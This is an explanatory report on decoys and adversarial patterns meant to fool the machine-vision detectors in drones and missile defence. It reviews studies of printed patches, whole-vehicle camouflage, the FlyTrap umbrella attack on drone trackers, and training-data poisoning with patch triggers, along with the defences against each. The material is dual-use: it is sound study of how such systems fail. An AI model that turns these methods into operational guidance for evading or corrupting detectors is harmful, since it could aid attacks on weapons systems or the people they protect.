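Decoys fool detectors because training adjusts the network only to match human labels. If nearly every picture labeled "tank" shows a long barrel, a turret and tracks, the network's score for "tank" will come to depend on some mix of these, because that lowers the error. The error doesn't depend on whether the object weighs 40 tonnes or can fire, since neither appears in the picture. A plywood barrel on an inflatable turret can therefore raise the score as much as steel ones do.

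Six of the seven vehicle types in the camouflage test by Stein and colleagues have a similar barrel, turret, hull and tracks. These parts presumably help a detector tell armour from everything else, so a decoy with all four in roughly the right places doesn't have to match any particular tank. The detector's score can also depend on things unrelated to tanks. For example, if most of the tanks in the training images stood in mud, mud will raise the score a little. Stripes on a real truck can hide it from a detector because the detector relies on very specific features, a weakness engineers call "brittleness", according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). A decoy exploits the same weakness to be detected as a real vehicle.

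People judge by appearance too, but they can also notice missing evidence, such as a tank that has left no tracks in the snow. According to the American military definition in a paper by Finabel (2025), a European army cooperation body, a decoy is meant to "deceive enemy surveillance devices or mislead enemy evaluation". A decoy has to do both against most weapons, but it only has to deceive the software of an autonomous weapon, because no person evaluates what the detector flags.

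Retraining the detector on pictures of decoys labelled "decoy" can make its "tank" score depend on whatever separates the two, such as a sagging barrel, but only if the difference shows up in the picture. With the basic camera from the last section (640 pixels across a 60-degree view), one pixel covers 54 centimetres at a distance of 300 metres, so an air valve or a mooring rope disappears. At 50 metres a pixel covers 9 centimetres and the sagging barrel may be visible, but a drone moving at 30 metres per second is then less than two seconds from impact.

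Two American air-defence officers make a similar point about human analysts in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Jamming and air defences have pushed both sides in Ukraine towards cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution video, so Ukraine's dummy Patriot air-defence batteries don't need much detail. Their builders use painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment.

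### From painted outlines to models that move

The simplest decoy is an outline painted on flat ground. It can look right from straight above, for instance to a satellite, but it has no height. To a drone 200 metres up and 500 metres away, an outline pointing towards the drone looks squashed to 40% of its length and shows none of a real vehicle's front or sides. A painted shadow also matches the sun at only one time of day.

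A flat plywood cut-out has height but looks right from only one side. An inflatable tank keeps its shape from most angles, so an ordinary camera may need to be close to expose it. A thermal camera can expose it more easily because thin fabric warms and cools with the air within minutes, while tonnes of steel take hours. A plain inflatable also has no part as hot as a running engine. Radar can expose it too, because radar waves mostly pass through fabric.

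Decoy builders have ways to fool both sensors. Many inflatable decoys now contain heat sources that make them closely resemble real vehicles to a thermal sensor, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet citing the British broadcaster Forces News. Heat in the wrong place may still reveal a decoy, but only if the camera is close enough to show where the heat is.

To fool radar, decoy builders add something reflective. Ukrinform, relaying the Associated Press, reports that the Russians sometimes attach a silver-painted foam ball to an unarmed drone to make it look larger. A radar that measures only the strength of an echo can't distinguish a small, highly reflective object from a large one. A radar with finer resolution might show the decoy as a single bright point, whereas an aircraft would appear as several. NextGen Defense reports that China claims to have improved its radars in this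 way by combining AI with a technique called inverse synthetic aperture. As a target turns, some parts move towards the radar and others away from it, and the software uses these differences in speed to build an image of the target's shape.

The most elaborate decoys move or transmit. Finabel's examples include fake radars on the ground and drones that imitate electromagnetic emissions. A dummy on wheels can fool software that ignores stationary objects, and a fake radar that transmits can attract a weapon like the Harpy, which searches for radar signals. A camera could show that there is no radar vehicle around the transmitter. Weight is the hardest property to copy in a wheeled dummy, since a light frame leaves shallow tracks and bounces over bumps that a tank would flatten.

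Some sensor would expose each of these decoys, but a weapon can use only the sensors it carries. An unheated inflatable decoy may be enough to fool a drone whose only sensor is a daylight camera.

### Two detectors and forty objects

A detector's decoy acceptance rate is the share of decoys it flags as real targets. Suppose an area contains 10 vehicles and 30 decoys, and an army sends one drone at each object its detector flags. Detectors A and B both flag 90% of the vehicles, but A also flags 60% of the decoys and B flags 10%.

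share of strikes on vehicles = vehicles flagged / (vehicles flagged + decoys × acceptance rate)

For A this is 9 / (9 + 18), or one third. For B it is 9 / (9 + 3), or three quarters. If the defender puts out 90 decoys instead of 30, the shares fall to 14% for A and 50% for B.

| Detector | Vehicles flagged (of 10) | Decoys flagged (of 30) | Strikes on vehicles | Decoys flagged (of 90) | Strikes on vehicles |
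|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 18 | 33% | 54 | 14% |
| B | 9 | 3 | 75% | 9 | 50% |
| A with a higher threshold | 4 | 3 | 57% | 9 | 31% |

A test on pictures that contain no decoys could give A and B the same score, because they find the same share of vehicles.

In the formula, only the product of the number of decoys and the acceptance rate matters. Ninety crude decoys B accepts 10% of the time do as much harm as 30 better ones it accepts 30% of the time. A defender with limited room on its trucks must choose between quality and quantity. Missile engineers have the same problem, and *Computational methods for decoy discrimination and optimal targeting in ballistic missile defense* looks for the mix that lets the most warheads survive within a given weight or volume limit.

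### How far apart the scores are

If A's user raises the confidence threshold until A accepts only 10% of decoys, as B does, A finds only 40% of the vehicles (last row of the table). Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s to study radar and human perception, explains why. It treats how well a detector can distinguish two kinds of object as separate from the threshold the user chooses.

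Suppose the vehicles' scores form a bell curve around one average, and the decoys' scores form an equally wide bell curve around a lower average. The measure of separation, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread:

d' = (average vehicle score − average decoy score) / standard deviation

If A flags 90% of vehicles, their average score lies 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold. If it flags 60% of decoys, their average score lies 0.25 above it. The difference, A's d', is about 1.0. B also flags 90% of vehicles but only 10% of decoys, so the decoys' average score lies 1.28 below the threshold and B's d' is about 2.6.

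Raising the threshold doesn't move the curves. To accept only 10% of decoys, A's threshold must be 1.28 standard deviations above the decoys' average score, which is 0.25 standard deviations above the vehicles' average. Only 40% of the vehicles score that high.

A poor view can make B a much worse detector. Weiner and Rocklin, in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, point out that measurement errors widen both curves and make them overlap more. If rain or distance doubles the spread of B's scores, its d' falls to 1.3. B would then have to accept half the decoys to keep finding 90% of vehicles.

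In theory, a modest improvement in a detector lets it cope with many more decoys. Suppose a detector finds 90% of vehicles and must keep three quarters of its strikes on vehicles. Among 90 decoys, it needs a d' (the separation between its scores for vehicles and for decoys) of about 3.1. Among 900 decoys it needs about 4.0, so a tenfold increase in decoys requires a d' only about 30% higher. But with 900 decoys, the detector can mistake no more than one decoy in 300 for a vehicle. That error rate depends on the far edge of the bell curve, where real scores are least likely to follow it, and one batch of unusually good decoys would be enough to make the calculation wrong.

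Engineers also have to find out what the curves look like. Silberman describes how they do this for missile defence. They simulate a range of sensor signatures for each kind of object, choose features such as temperature, model how these vary, draw a boundary between the kinds, and calculate how often that boundary will misclassify an object. *Parametric analysis of target/decoy performance* does a similar calculation with temperature, visible area and speed of rotation to find how different a target and decoy must be before a sensor can easily tell them apart. The answer holds only for decoys that behave like the simulated ones.

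A high threshold is too risky for some users. Decoys make up most of the drones in some Russian attacks on Ukrainian cities, according to the report that Ukrinform relays, but the defenders can't tell from radar which drones carry explosives, so they can't risk letting any through. In effect, they set their threshold near zero and accept that they will waste shots on decoys.

### Second looks and surroundings

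More frames can raise the separation. If every look gave an independent score, averaging six looks would bring A's d' up to 2.5, almost as high as B's. But a convincing decoy is usually still convincing in the next frame. Let ρ be the share of the variation in scores that belongs to the object itself and stays the same at every look. With n looks:

separation = d' / √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If ρ is 0.5, A's separation cannot exceed 1.45, however many frames the software averages. At 1.45, A would still accept 43% of decoys when it finds 90% of vehicles.

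A view from a new angle helps more than another frame from the same angle because it can show features that were hidden or distorted. Resch gives an example from missile defence. If a radar sees the largest piece of a broken-up missile end-on and a smaller piece from the side, the smaller one looks larger. On the ground, a cut-out or painted outline may not fool a sensor that sees it from the other side. A drone flying at 30 metres per second takes about 16 seconds to fly halfway round a parked object at a distance of 150 metres, and the defenders can use that time to shoot at it or jam it.

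A different kind of sensor can add even more. If two sensors make independent errors, their combined d' is the square root of the sum of their squared d' values. A daylight camera with a d' of 1.0 and a thermal camera with a d' of 2.0 together have a d' of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. If the decoy builder then adds a heater that brings the thermal d' to zero, the total falls to 1.0. CSIS recommends variety for similar reasons in missile defence, where radars at different frequencies and sensors in the air or in space give different views of the same cloud of objects.

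An object's surroundings and the activity around it can help identify a decoy without relying on its appearance. A vehicle usually leaves tracks leading to where it is parked, and crews come and go. In the Modern War Institute article's example, someone watching a strike video for the second time might recognise a dummy Patriot because the generator is the wrong type, the interceptors seem to be made of wood, and a crew member calmly drives a tow truck up to the "destroyed" radar. By the time of that second viewing, the attack is over and the real battery may have moved.

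Software could use such clues before an attack, for example by comparing today's picture with yesterday's and lowering the score of anything that hasn't moved. Ukrainian units already do things that would make this harder, such as keeping a team near the dummy to reposition its fake radar and launchers and to tend to it after a strike as if it were real.

### Real targets disguised as decoys

Ukraine's real Patriot units also tightly control when their radars transmit. This makes the wooden radars more believable, because a radar's silence no longer shows that it is fake. Engineers have analysed in detail how nuclear missiles could use the same tactic of making the real target resemble a decoy.

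*Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) examined an American plan to destroy nuclear warheads by ramming them in space. Space has no air to slow objects down, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker could release light replicas of the warhead, but they would have to match its shape, radar echo, wobble and temperature, because the defender could use even one small difference to pick out the warhead. The attacker could prevent this by making every replica slightly different from the others, so that the warhead would not stand out.

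The attacker could also disguise the warhead as a decoy, which the study calls anti-simulation. It would put the warhead in a balloon with a metal coating that radar waves can't get through, and release it among dozens of empty ones. Suitable paint or small heaters would keep all the balloons within the same range of temperatures, and strings or spacers would hold the warhead in place so that its balloon moved normally. Making a warhead look like a balloon is easier than making a cheap object look like a warhead.

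Anti-simulation also exploits the way defenders save time. With hundreds of objects to sort through, they may immediately discard any that don't look like the warhead they expect and examine only the rest. They could then discard the disguised warhead and fire interceptors at a decoy that looks like an undisguised warhead.

A similar trick could work on land. Soldiers could hang loose fabric and false seams on a real tank, or paint it to look like a burnt-out wreck. A detector that has learned to recognize decoys may then label the tank as one. In signal detection terms, the disguise lowers the vehicles' average score instead of raising the decoys'. If it lowers the average by one standard deviation, B finds only 61% of vehicles at its old threshold. To find 90% again, B would have to accept 39% of decoys instead of 10%.

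In the missile case, the balloons are eventually exposed when they reach the atmosphere, where air slows the lighter, empty ones more than the one with the warhead. Sessler and colleagues argue that this may come too late for interceptors that have to hit their targets in space, and that the attacker could add heavier decoys to cause more confusion. In their example, a defender with 250 interceptors faces two warheads and 500 decoys, and has less than a 25% chance of stopping both warheads. This assumes that the defender can't tell any of the objects apart, which critics of the study doubt.

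CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* argues against the study with historical examples. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested inflatable decoys against its own experimental missile defence. According to the defence system's chief designer, who had an interest in the result, his operators could tell the decoys apart and intercepted the missile early. The first American decoys for the Polaris submarine missile were too small for the low-frequency Soviet radars to detect, so they could not have distracted the defence. CSIS concludes that the real cost of a decoy is proving that it works. By 1991, a single American test flight could cost up to $100 million.

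JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the American government, came closer to Sessler's view. Its *MDA Discrimination* (2010) found that an attacker with reasonable time, money and expertise can in principle field countermeasures that the defence can't handle at any reasonable extra cost. This is compatible with CSIS's account of the history, because an engineer may be able to build a working decoy without being able to find out whether it works.

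American tests haven't settled the question. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests* (2019) found that none of the 18 intercept tests of the system through 2018 included realistic decoys. The group, which published Sessler's study and has long criticised the system, says in a second 2019 paper that the test decoys and the warhead looked very different to the interceptor's sensor. The interceptor also received a description of each object in advance, and later tests left out the decoys that had proved difficult. Passing such tests shows only that a system can reject decoys it already has a description of.

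### Will better AI see through decoys?

Better software can't help if the sensor doesn't capture any difference between a target and a decoy. If a tank under a cover and an empty frame under the same cover produce the same pixels, d' is zero and no detector can do better than chance. With 10 tanks and 30 frames, three quarters of the strikes would hit empty frames on average, whatever the threshold.

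If the sensor captures a difference between a decoy and a real target, developers can often retrain the detector to use it. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says he expects any particular paint scheme to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the software on thousands of images of vehicles with that paint. Retraining should also work against a standard inflatable tank that an army buys by the hundred. It would probably help less against dummies that soldiers build from whatever wreckage they have, since no two look alike.

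Layton (2021), in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, predicted that the main use of AI in combat over the short to medium term would be to "find and fool". He argued that AI is better and much faster than people at finding things in a cluttered background, but easy to deceive. The Ukrainian officer whose AI-assisted drones missed tanks in open fields would probably disagree that AI is better at finding things, at least when it runs on the small computers that drones carry. A detector that finds more real vehicles also doesn't necessarily accept fewer decoys. If its developer never trained it on decoys, it may accept more of them, because it has become better at recognising a turret or a barrel.

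*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) reviews a book by Edward Geist on whether AI could find hidden nuclear missiles and submarines. Geist argues on theoretical grounds that computers can't be relied on to see through deception, partly because of computing time. A computer has to check that each new piece of information fits with all the others, and in the worst case this work grows faster than anyone can add computing power. Lin replies that commanders may seldom face the worst case and that an approximate answer may be good enough. The argument barely applies to a drone that examines one object, because its detector does roughly the same amount of computing for every frame.

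Geist's other reason does apply to drones. Some of the data may be false, so using it requires a theory of which parts to distrust, and the data alone can't supply that theory. A warm, tank-shaped object is strong evidence of a tank if the enemy has no heated decoys, but much weaker evidence if it has hundreds. Before the drone takes off, somebody has to estimate how many decoys the enemy has, and the enemy will try to make that estimate wrong.

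Deception is most likely to work when the weapon has few sensors and little time, and when the defender knows what those sensors measure. Lin thinks the side that hides has the advantage here, because it knows its own equipment and can test its countermeasures against a simulated attack. But the designers of the Polaris decoys were at a disadvantage, because they knew too little about the Soviet radars.

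In Ukraine, captured drones can give decoy builders the knowledge that the Polaris designers lacked. An army that recovers a working computer with unencrypted software, like those Ukrainian investigators found in the Molniyas, may be able to run the detector on pictures of its own dummies and measure how many fool it. It could also use the detector to compute an adversarial pattern. But as CSIS notes of missile defence, the other side can change its software quickly and without the decoys' owner knowing. The army may then have to recover another intact drone to find out whether its dummies still work.

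## How well do adversarial patterns work outside the laboratory?

On a screen, adversarial patterns can make a detector miss nearly everything. When researchers print the patterns and film them from the air, the results range from an 80% cut in the detector's score to no effect.

### How a pattern lowers a score

Training changes the numbers inside a network. To make an adversarial pattern, a program leaves those numbers alone and changes the picture. It pastes random colours onto the vehicles in a set of photographs, runs the detector, calculates which small change to each dot of colour would lower the score, makes those changes, and moves on to more photographs. In Woo and Lee (2026), *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, the program minimises a sum of three terms:

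total = highest score in the picture + a × (colours a printer can't reproduce) + b × (abrupt changes of colour)

The score is the network's estimate that a box contains an object of any kind. With the weight b at zero, one pattern lowered scores by 33% on average. A moderate value increased the reduction to 81%, but a very high value smoothed the pattern into almost a single colour, and the reduction fell to 47%.

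A printed pattern never reaches the detector exactly as the program computed it. Ink shifts the colours, glare washes them out, and shade darkens them. Distance degrades the pattern more. A sheet 1.2 metres wide is only about two pixels wide at 300 metres with the basic 640-pixel camera used earlier, so the camera blends the whole design into a few average colours. A sheet on a flat roof also looks squashed from a low angle, as does a decoy painted on the ground.

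The program can allow for some changes in distance, angle and lighting by randomly resizing, turning and brightening the pattern while it optimises. The pattern then works fairly well in many conditions instead of very well in one.

### What the attacker has to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole network and can calculate the effect of every change to the pattern. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of network but not its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most feed in images and see the output. An attacker who can't do even that has to compute the pattern on another network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the weapon's network.

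An attacker with full access to both the network and the camera feed can greatly reduce detection accuracy. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested this on videos of seven Soviet-designed military vehicles, a pickup and an SUV, filmed between 1 and 4.5 kilometres away. They laid one faint pattern over the entire frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the brightness range. The median drop in mean average precision (mAP), a measure of detection accuracy, was more than 95%, even at distances and on vehicles they had not used to compute the pattern.

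This attack requires access to the camera or its video stream as well as knowledge of the network, so nobody could carry it out with paint. Van Lier and colleagues think military security makes such an attack unlikely, and they present it as the worst case.

### Patterns seen from above

The first work on hiding aircraft from aerial detectors also came from TNO, with a co-author from the Dutch defence ministry. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) pasted patterns onto aircraft in satellite and aerial photographs, then ran YOLOv2, an early YOLO detector, on the images. They used the detector's own results on the unpatched images as the ground truth, so its average precision without patches was 100% by definition.

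A computed pattern covering 4% of the box around each aircraft lowered that to 5.6%. Random colours over the same area lowered it to 52.3%, so about half the drop came from covering part of the aircraft. With patches a quarter as large, the computed pattern lowered it to 37.8% and random colours to 94.0%. A computed pattern beside the aircraft lowered it only to 83.3%, compared with 99.0% for random colours.

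Even on screen, the large pattern's advantage over random colours fell from 47 points to 24 when the group pasted it at the small size. They never printed a pattern, though they expected a printed one to work about as well.

Printed patterns lowered a detector's scores in two outdoor tests, but less consistently in the second. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes placing the patterns on and around three cars, which were filmed on a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres. On the street, a sheet measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres on the roof of a car cut the detector's average score to between 20% and 34% of its usual value. In the car park, the scores for the three cars fell to 21%, 51% and 75%. If a detector reports only objects that score at least 0.5, a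 car that normally scores 0.9 would be missed at 34% of its usual score (0.31) but still reported at 75% (0.68).

The test favoured the attacker because the group had optimised the patterns for the same detector, using photographs of the same street and car park. The field test also compared patched cars with bare ones, not with cars under random colours. On screen, random colours on the roof had lowered scores by 29% in the street scene and 51% in the car park, so some of the effect in the field may not have come from the optimisation.

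In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), from the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested printed patterns outdoors. They drove a Jeep around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it, mostly from about 120 metres up. They attacked four versions of a detector called Faster R-CNN. When added to images digitally, their larger pattern cut one version's mean average precision (mAP) from 45% to zero and another's from 71% to 2%. They then printed patterns on sheets up to 1.2 metres square, fixed them to the Jeep or laid them along its route, and recorded 22 videos. They found no frame in which a printed pattern worked.

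Close-up phone pictures of the printed patterns still made the detector report objects that weren't there, so printing alone had not ruined them. The team suspects the difference in scale made them fail. One of the patterns covered a square 48 metres across in the satellite images used to compute it, 40 times as wide as the printed sheet. In a digital picture, shrinking a pattern to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely.

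Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the real-world threat "may be overstated". That is fair for the patterns they tried, but they computed all but one of them without random resizing or other variations, and they had only lightly trained the detectors. Their patterns were also meant to create false detections and draw attention away from real objects, rather than lower the score of the vehicle underneath. Du's group flew lower, varied the patterns during optimisation, and knew the site. Together, the results suggest that a printed pattern can work when the attacker knows the detector, the place and roughly the height of the camera, and that it can fail completely when those change.

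More recent work has not closed the gap between digital and field results. In Woo and Lee's digital tests on the street scene, a roof pattern cut mAP from 56.2% to 6.0%, while random colours cut it to 20.0%. Strips around the car lowered the detector's scores even more than a roof pattern. But their table of field results credits Du and colleagues and repeats the same figures, so it is not a second field test. In those results, the strips were less effective than the roof sheet, leaving 43% and 75% of the usual score. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof sheet moves with the car and stays visible, while strips on the ground depend on exact placement and viewing angle.

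They also conclude that preparing patterns for rain, fog and snow doesn't help, but this is doubtful. Patterns optimised with simulated weather generally lowered scores less, yet they were stronger in every placement by mAP, the other measure used. Whether enough vehicles fall below the threshold matters more than a large average cut in scores.

Tests described as "physical" can also be very modest. For *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024), researchers photographed a model car with a 2-centimetre patch on its roof to imitate a drone's view from 30 to 60 metres. The patch lowered mean average precision (mAP) to 27.4%, compared with 30.8% for an older method. A model car can reproduce how large a real car would look in the picture, but not 60 metres of haze or the vibration of a flying camera.

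### Painting the whole vehicle

A pattern over the whole vehicle fills more of the camera's image and stays visible from the side, but it has to work on curved surfaces and in changing light. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) finds that earlier designs are still unreliable when the view or the light changes, because their makers optimised them in crude simulations and for average performance. Suppose a paint scheme hides a car completely from seven directions out of eight and not at all from the last. The average detection rate is only 12.5%, but a drone that flies around the car will find it.

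Their method builds a realistic 3D model from photographs and separates the colour of the paint from the light falling on it. It then looks for the views and lighting in which the camouflage performs worst and improves it there. By the developers' own figures, this lowered average precision by 6.56% more than the best competing method on screen and 6.12% more in physical tests. The gain is modest for a method that adds so much realism. The developers were also studying the danger to self-driving cars, whose cameras usually see other vehicles from road level.

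### An umbrella that draws drones in

The clearest demonstration on commercial products attacks the tracker instead of the detector. Many camera drones can follow a person at a constant distance. The software draws a box around the person, and the drone flies closer if the box shrinks, because that normally means the person is moving away. In *FlyTrap*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas to make the box shrink onto a small part of the umbrella. If the box shrinks to half its height, the drone closes to half its original distance before the box returns to its original size.

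The group first attacked trackers whose networks they had access to. They carried a drone by hand along the ground, starting 6 to 12 metres away and moving it forward as the tracker would have directed. They report bringing it within 9 metres every time, but some of the starting points were already closer than that. The stricter criterion of half a metre is more informative. Patterns designed to keep shrinking the tracker's box as the drone approached met this criterion every time on both networks tried, while simpler patterns never did.

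They then flew three commercial drones without access to their software, ten times each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Drawn within 9 m | Drawn within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | does not apply | does not apply | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | does not apply | does not apply | 80% |

Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. In a separate demonstration, the researchers caught the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun once it had come close enough.

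Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern looks like a standing person, which may explain why it transferred. In digital tests, the patterns that kept shrinking the box succeeded 53.6% of the time on the network they were made for and 4.0% on the others. The simpler patterns averaged 13.1% on other networks, and the human-shaped one did best among them at 18.2%. A pattern that shows a small person is partly a decoy, and the reported flights don't show how well an umbrella with an ordinary photograph of a person would have worked. In the digital tests, a photograph succeeded 36.0% of the time, slightly more often than the simpler patterns did on the networks they were made for.

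### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence against a fragile pattern is to alter the image slightly before the detector processes it. Shrinking the image by a tenth would have defeated the desert team's digital patterns with almost no loss of speed. But Xie and colleagues point out that such changes don't work against patterns optimised across many random changes.

A second network can be trained to detect the patches. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022), of the American research group IQT Labs, trained one on ten patches from earlier studies. It detected those ten in new satellite images with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.999 out of 1. He then made 24 new patches for vehicles in drone footage and trained a patch detector on ten of them. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 from 0.55 to 0.38,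 but the patch detector averaged 0.68, so most patches were easier to find than the vehicles they were meant to hide.

The patch detector did badly on two black-and-white patterns unlike those it had trained on, scoring 0.13 and 0.12. One of these patterns also hid vehicles better than any other in the set. An attacker who expects a patch detector would therefore choose an unusual pattern.

A patch detector as large as the main one would roughly halve the frame rate. In Ye and Kyrkou's tests, the smallest YOLO11 ran at 43.7 frames a second on 10 watts, so adding a similar network would cut that to about 22. The weapon also needs a rule for what to do when it finds a patch. If it attacks every patch, the enemy can lay printed patches on empty ground as decoys.

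Masking works the same way whatever the pattern looks like. The software makes many copies of each picture, covers a different part of each, and runs the detector on all of them. If the masks overlap enough and are larger than the patch, at least one copy hides the patch completely. For some methods, researchers can prove that no patch up to a stated size can change the result for a given picture. This is called a certified guarantee.

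Using 36 masks cuts the processing rate from 43.7 frames per second to 1.2, so a drone moving at 30 metres per second flies 25 metres between results. Accepting a detection from any masked copy of the image also adds false alarms. The guarantee doesn't help against a pattern that covers the whole vehicle, because a mask large enough to cover the pattern would also cover the vehicle. Most certified methods are for classifying objects, and Xie's group knows of none for trackers.

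Adversarial training puts patterned objects into the training set with their correct labels. It is the obvious defense against a pattern the enemy already uses. It slows training, because the developer has to compute new patterns as the network changes, and it often somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, but it doesn't slow the detector in flight. Woo and Lee recommend training with patterns in realistic positions on and around vehicles. A network may still fail on types of pattern it wasn't trained on.

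Using several sensors is the most direct defence against printed colours, because a pattern computed for an ordinary camera is not designed to affect a thermal one. If the weapon accepts a detection from either camera, the vehicle must be hidden from both. Accepting either detection also causes more false alarms, as in the earlier two-camera example, and the second camera adds weight and expense. Van Lier's digital overlay worked on infrared video too, so thermal detectors can also be fooled, but making such a pattern on a vehicle would require precise control of the vehicle's surface temperature.

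For trackers, some defences check whether the box behaves consistently. PercepGuard looks at how it moves and changes shape over several frames, and VOGUES also compares it with the output of a separate detector and with the person's pose. Xie's group tested both, then adapted its patterns to get past them. The figures are the share of cases in which each check raised an alarm:

| Check | Person without umbrella | Plain umbrella | FlyTrap pattern | Adapted pattern |
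|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard is almost useless against an attacker who knows about it. VOGUES still raises an alarm about half the time, but it raises one even more often for a plain umbrella. It also requires a detector and a pose estimator to run alongside the tracker. A range sensor might be a better check, because it would show the drone getting closer while the software estimates that the person is moving away.

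### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere before a detector is built. In one kind of poisoning attack, someone adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels, so the network learns to associate the patch with the wrong class. The same patch on a real tank could then make the detector misclassify it. Armies are vulnerable to this because developers often start from public image collections and pretrained networks.

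In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO tested data poisoning on 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. When they poisoned 20% of the training pictures, the patch produced the intended label, "military truck", in at most 10% of attempts. At 40%, it succeeded in up to 52.2%, but that detector's F1 on clean pictures fell from 94.2% to 71.5%, which a developer would probably notice. The detectors often mislabelled clean pictures as trucks as frequently as patched ones, so the false labels in the training data may have had more effect than the patch. Poisoning 20% of a collection the size of Ukraine's Avengers Labs, which has 5 million frames, would require a million poisoned frames, though a subtler method might need far fewer.

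The group's defence is a network that compresses and rebuilds ordinary pictures. It tends to rebuild patches poorly, so the software flags pictures with an unusually large error in one area. Given one poisoned and one clean picture from the military collection, it ranks the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. Developers can run it before training, so it takes no computing power on the drone, but they have to inspect or discard the clean pictures it flags by mistake. Most of the tests used one colourful patch, and a more natural-looking patch might be harder to find.

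### What this means for weapons

None of these experiments tested a weapon's detector. Most gave the attacker full access to a public network, in some cases an old one such as YOLOv3, from 2018. If an army trains small models on its own footage, the enemy will be less familiar with the network, and the transfer results suggest that a pattern computed on a public substitute would usually work much less well. How much less is uncertain, because the military detector may have been built from a public one. An enemy that captured a drone might also be able to compute the pattern on the drone's own detector.

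The viewing distance and angle are also less favourable than in the successful tests. Du's cameras looked down from 40 to 60 metres, whereas a Hornet locks on from 300 to 500 metres away and usually flies no higher than 200 metres, so its camera sees the vehicle at a slant. At that range, a roof-sized sheet is too small in the image to show any pattern unless the camera is much better than the basic one. At 50 metres the sheet would be about 13 pixels wide, but by then the drone may have switched to a simple tracker, and a bold pattern could even make the vehicle easier to track.

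Patterns are therefore most promising against autonomous weapons that search from low altitude and keep running the detector until impact. A human operator would probably notice a brightly patterned truck. FlyTrap uses a patterned umbrella to draw in drones that follow people at a distance, but it would be little help against a drone that carries a warhead, because it brings the drone closer to the person holding the umbrella.

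A working pattern could still do a lot of damage, because thousands of drones may run the same software and would all share its weakness until the developer retrained it. But before investing in one, an army would have to know that it works better than cheaper methods, a point Hartnett's team makes about nets and ordinary decoys. Random colours alone had a considerable effect in several of the digital tests. The zebra stripes on some vehicles in Ukraine, which are not known to be computed, may benefit from the same effect.

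## What has happened when armed forces tried to fool machine vision?

During NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav troops made dummy guns out of black logs on old truck wheels, and a dummy bridge out of plastic sheeting stretched across a river. These decoys had to fool people, because NATO pilots looked for vehicles by eye or on an infrared display. The pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) to avoid small anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-fired missiles.

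The number of strikes the decoys drew is still disputed. NATO acknowledged a few, while Yugoslav officers claimed far more. In September 1999 NATO said it had hit 93 tanks, 153 armoured personnel carriers and 389 guns and mortars. In May 2000 Newsweek reported that an unreleased US Air Force study could verify the destruction of only 14 tanks, 18 carriers and 20 guns.

The low count relied on wreckage that investigators found on the ground, while the high count also used cockpit video, satellite pictures and pilots' reports. A strike that left no wrecked tank could have hit a decoy, missed, or damaged a tank that the Yugoslav army later took home. There is no reliable count of the decoys either, so nobody can calculate what share of them fooled the pilots. Investigators could at least search the ground after that war, which they can't do in occupied Ukraine.

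The Kosovo decoys fit the way Western armies usually think about deception. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, explain that American doctrine aims deception at an enemy decision maker and treats the enemy's sensors as a way to reach that person. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, gives an example from Pokrovsk in January 2025, when his first task at a Ukrainian command post was to make a fake radio call for Russian eavesdroppers to hear. When a drone picks its own target, the detector replaces the decision maker. Maurin, who founded a decoy company, proposes that deception can affect such software but does not claim to have observed this.

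### Tyres and painted bombers

Old tyres began to appear on the wings of parked Russian bombers and strike aircraft in about August 2023. A satellite photograph from 28 August shows them on a Tu-95MS, a large propeller-driven bomber, at Engels-2 air base. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, recalls that TWZ was the first to suggest the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian cruise missiles and drones that steer by matching camera images.

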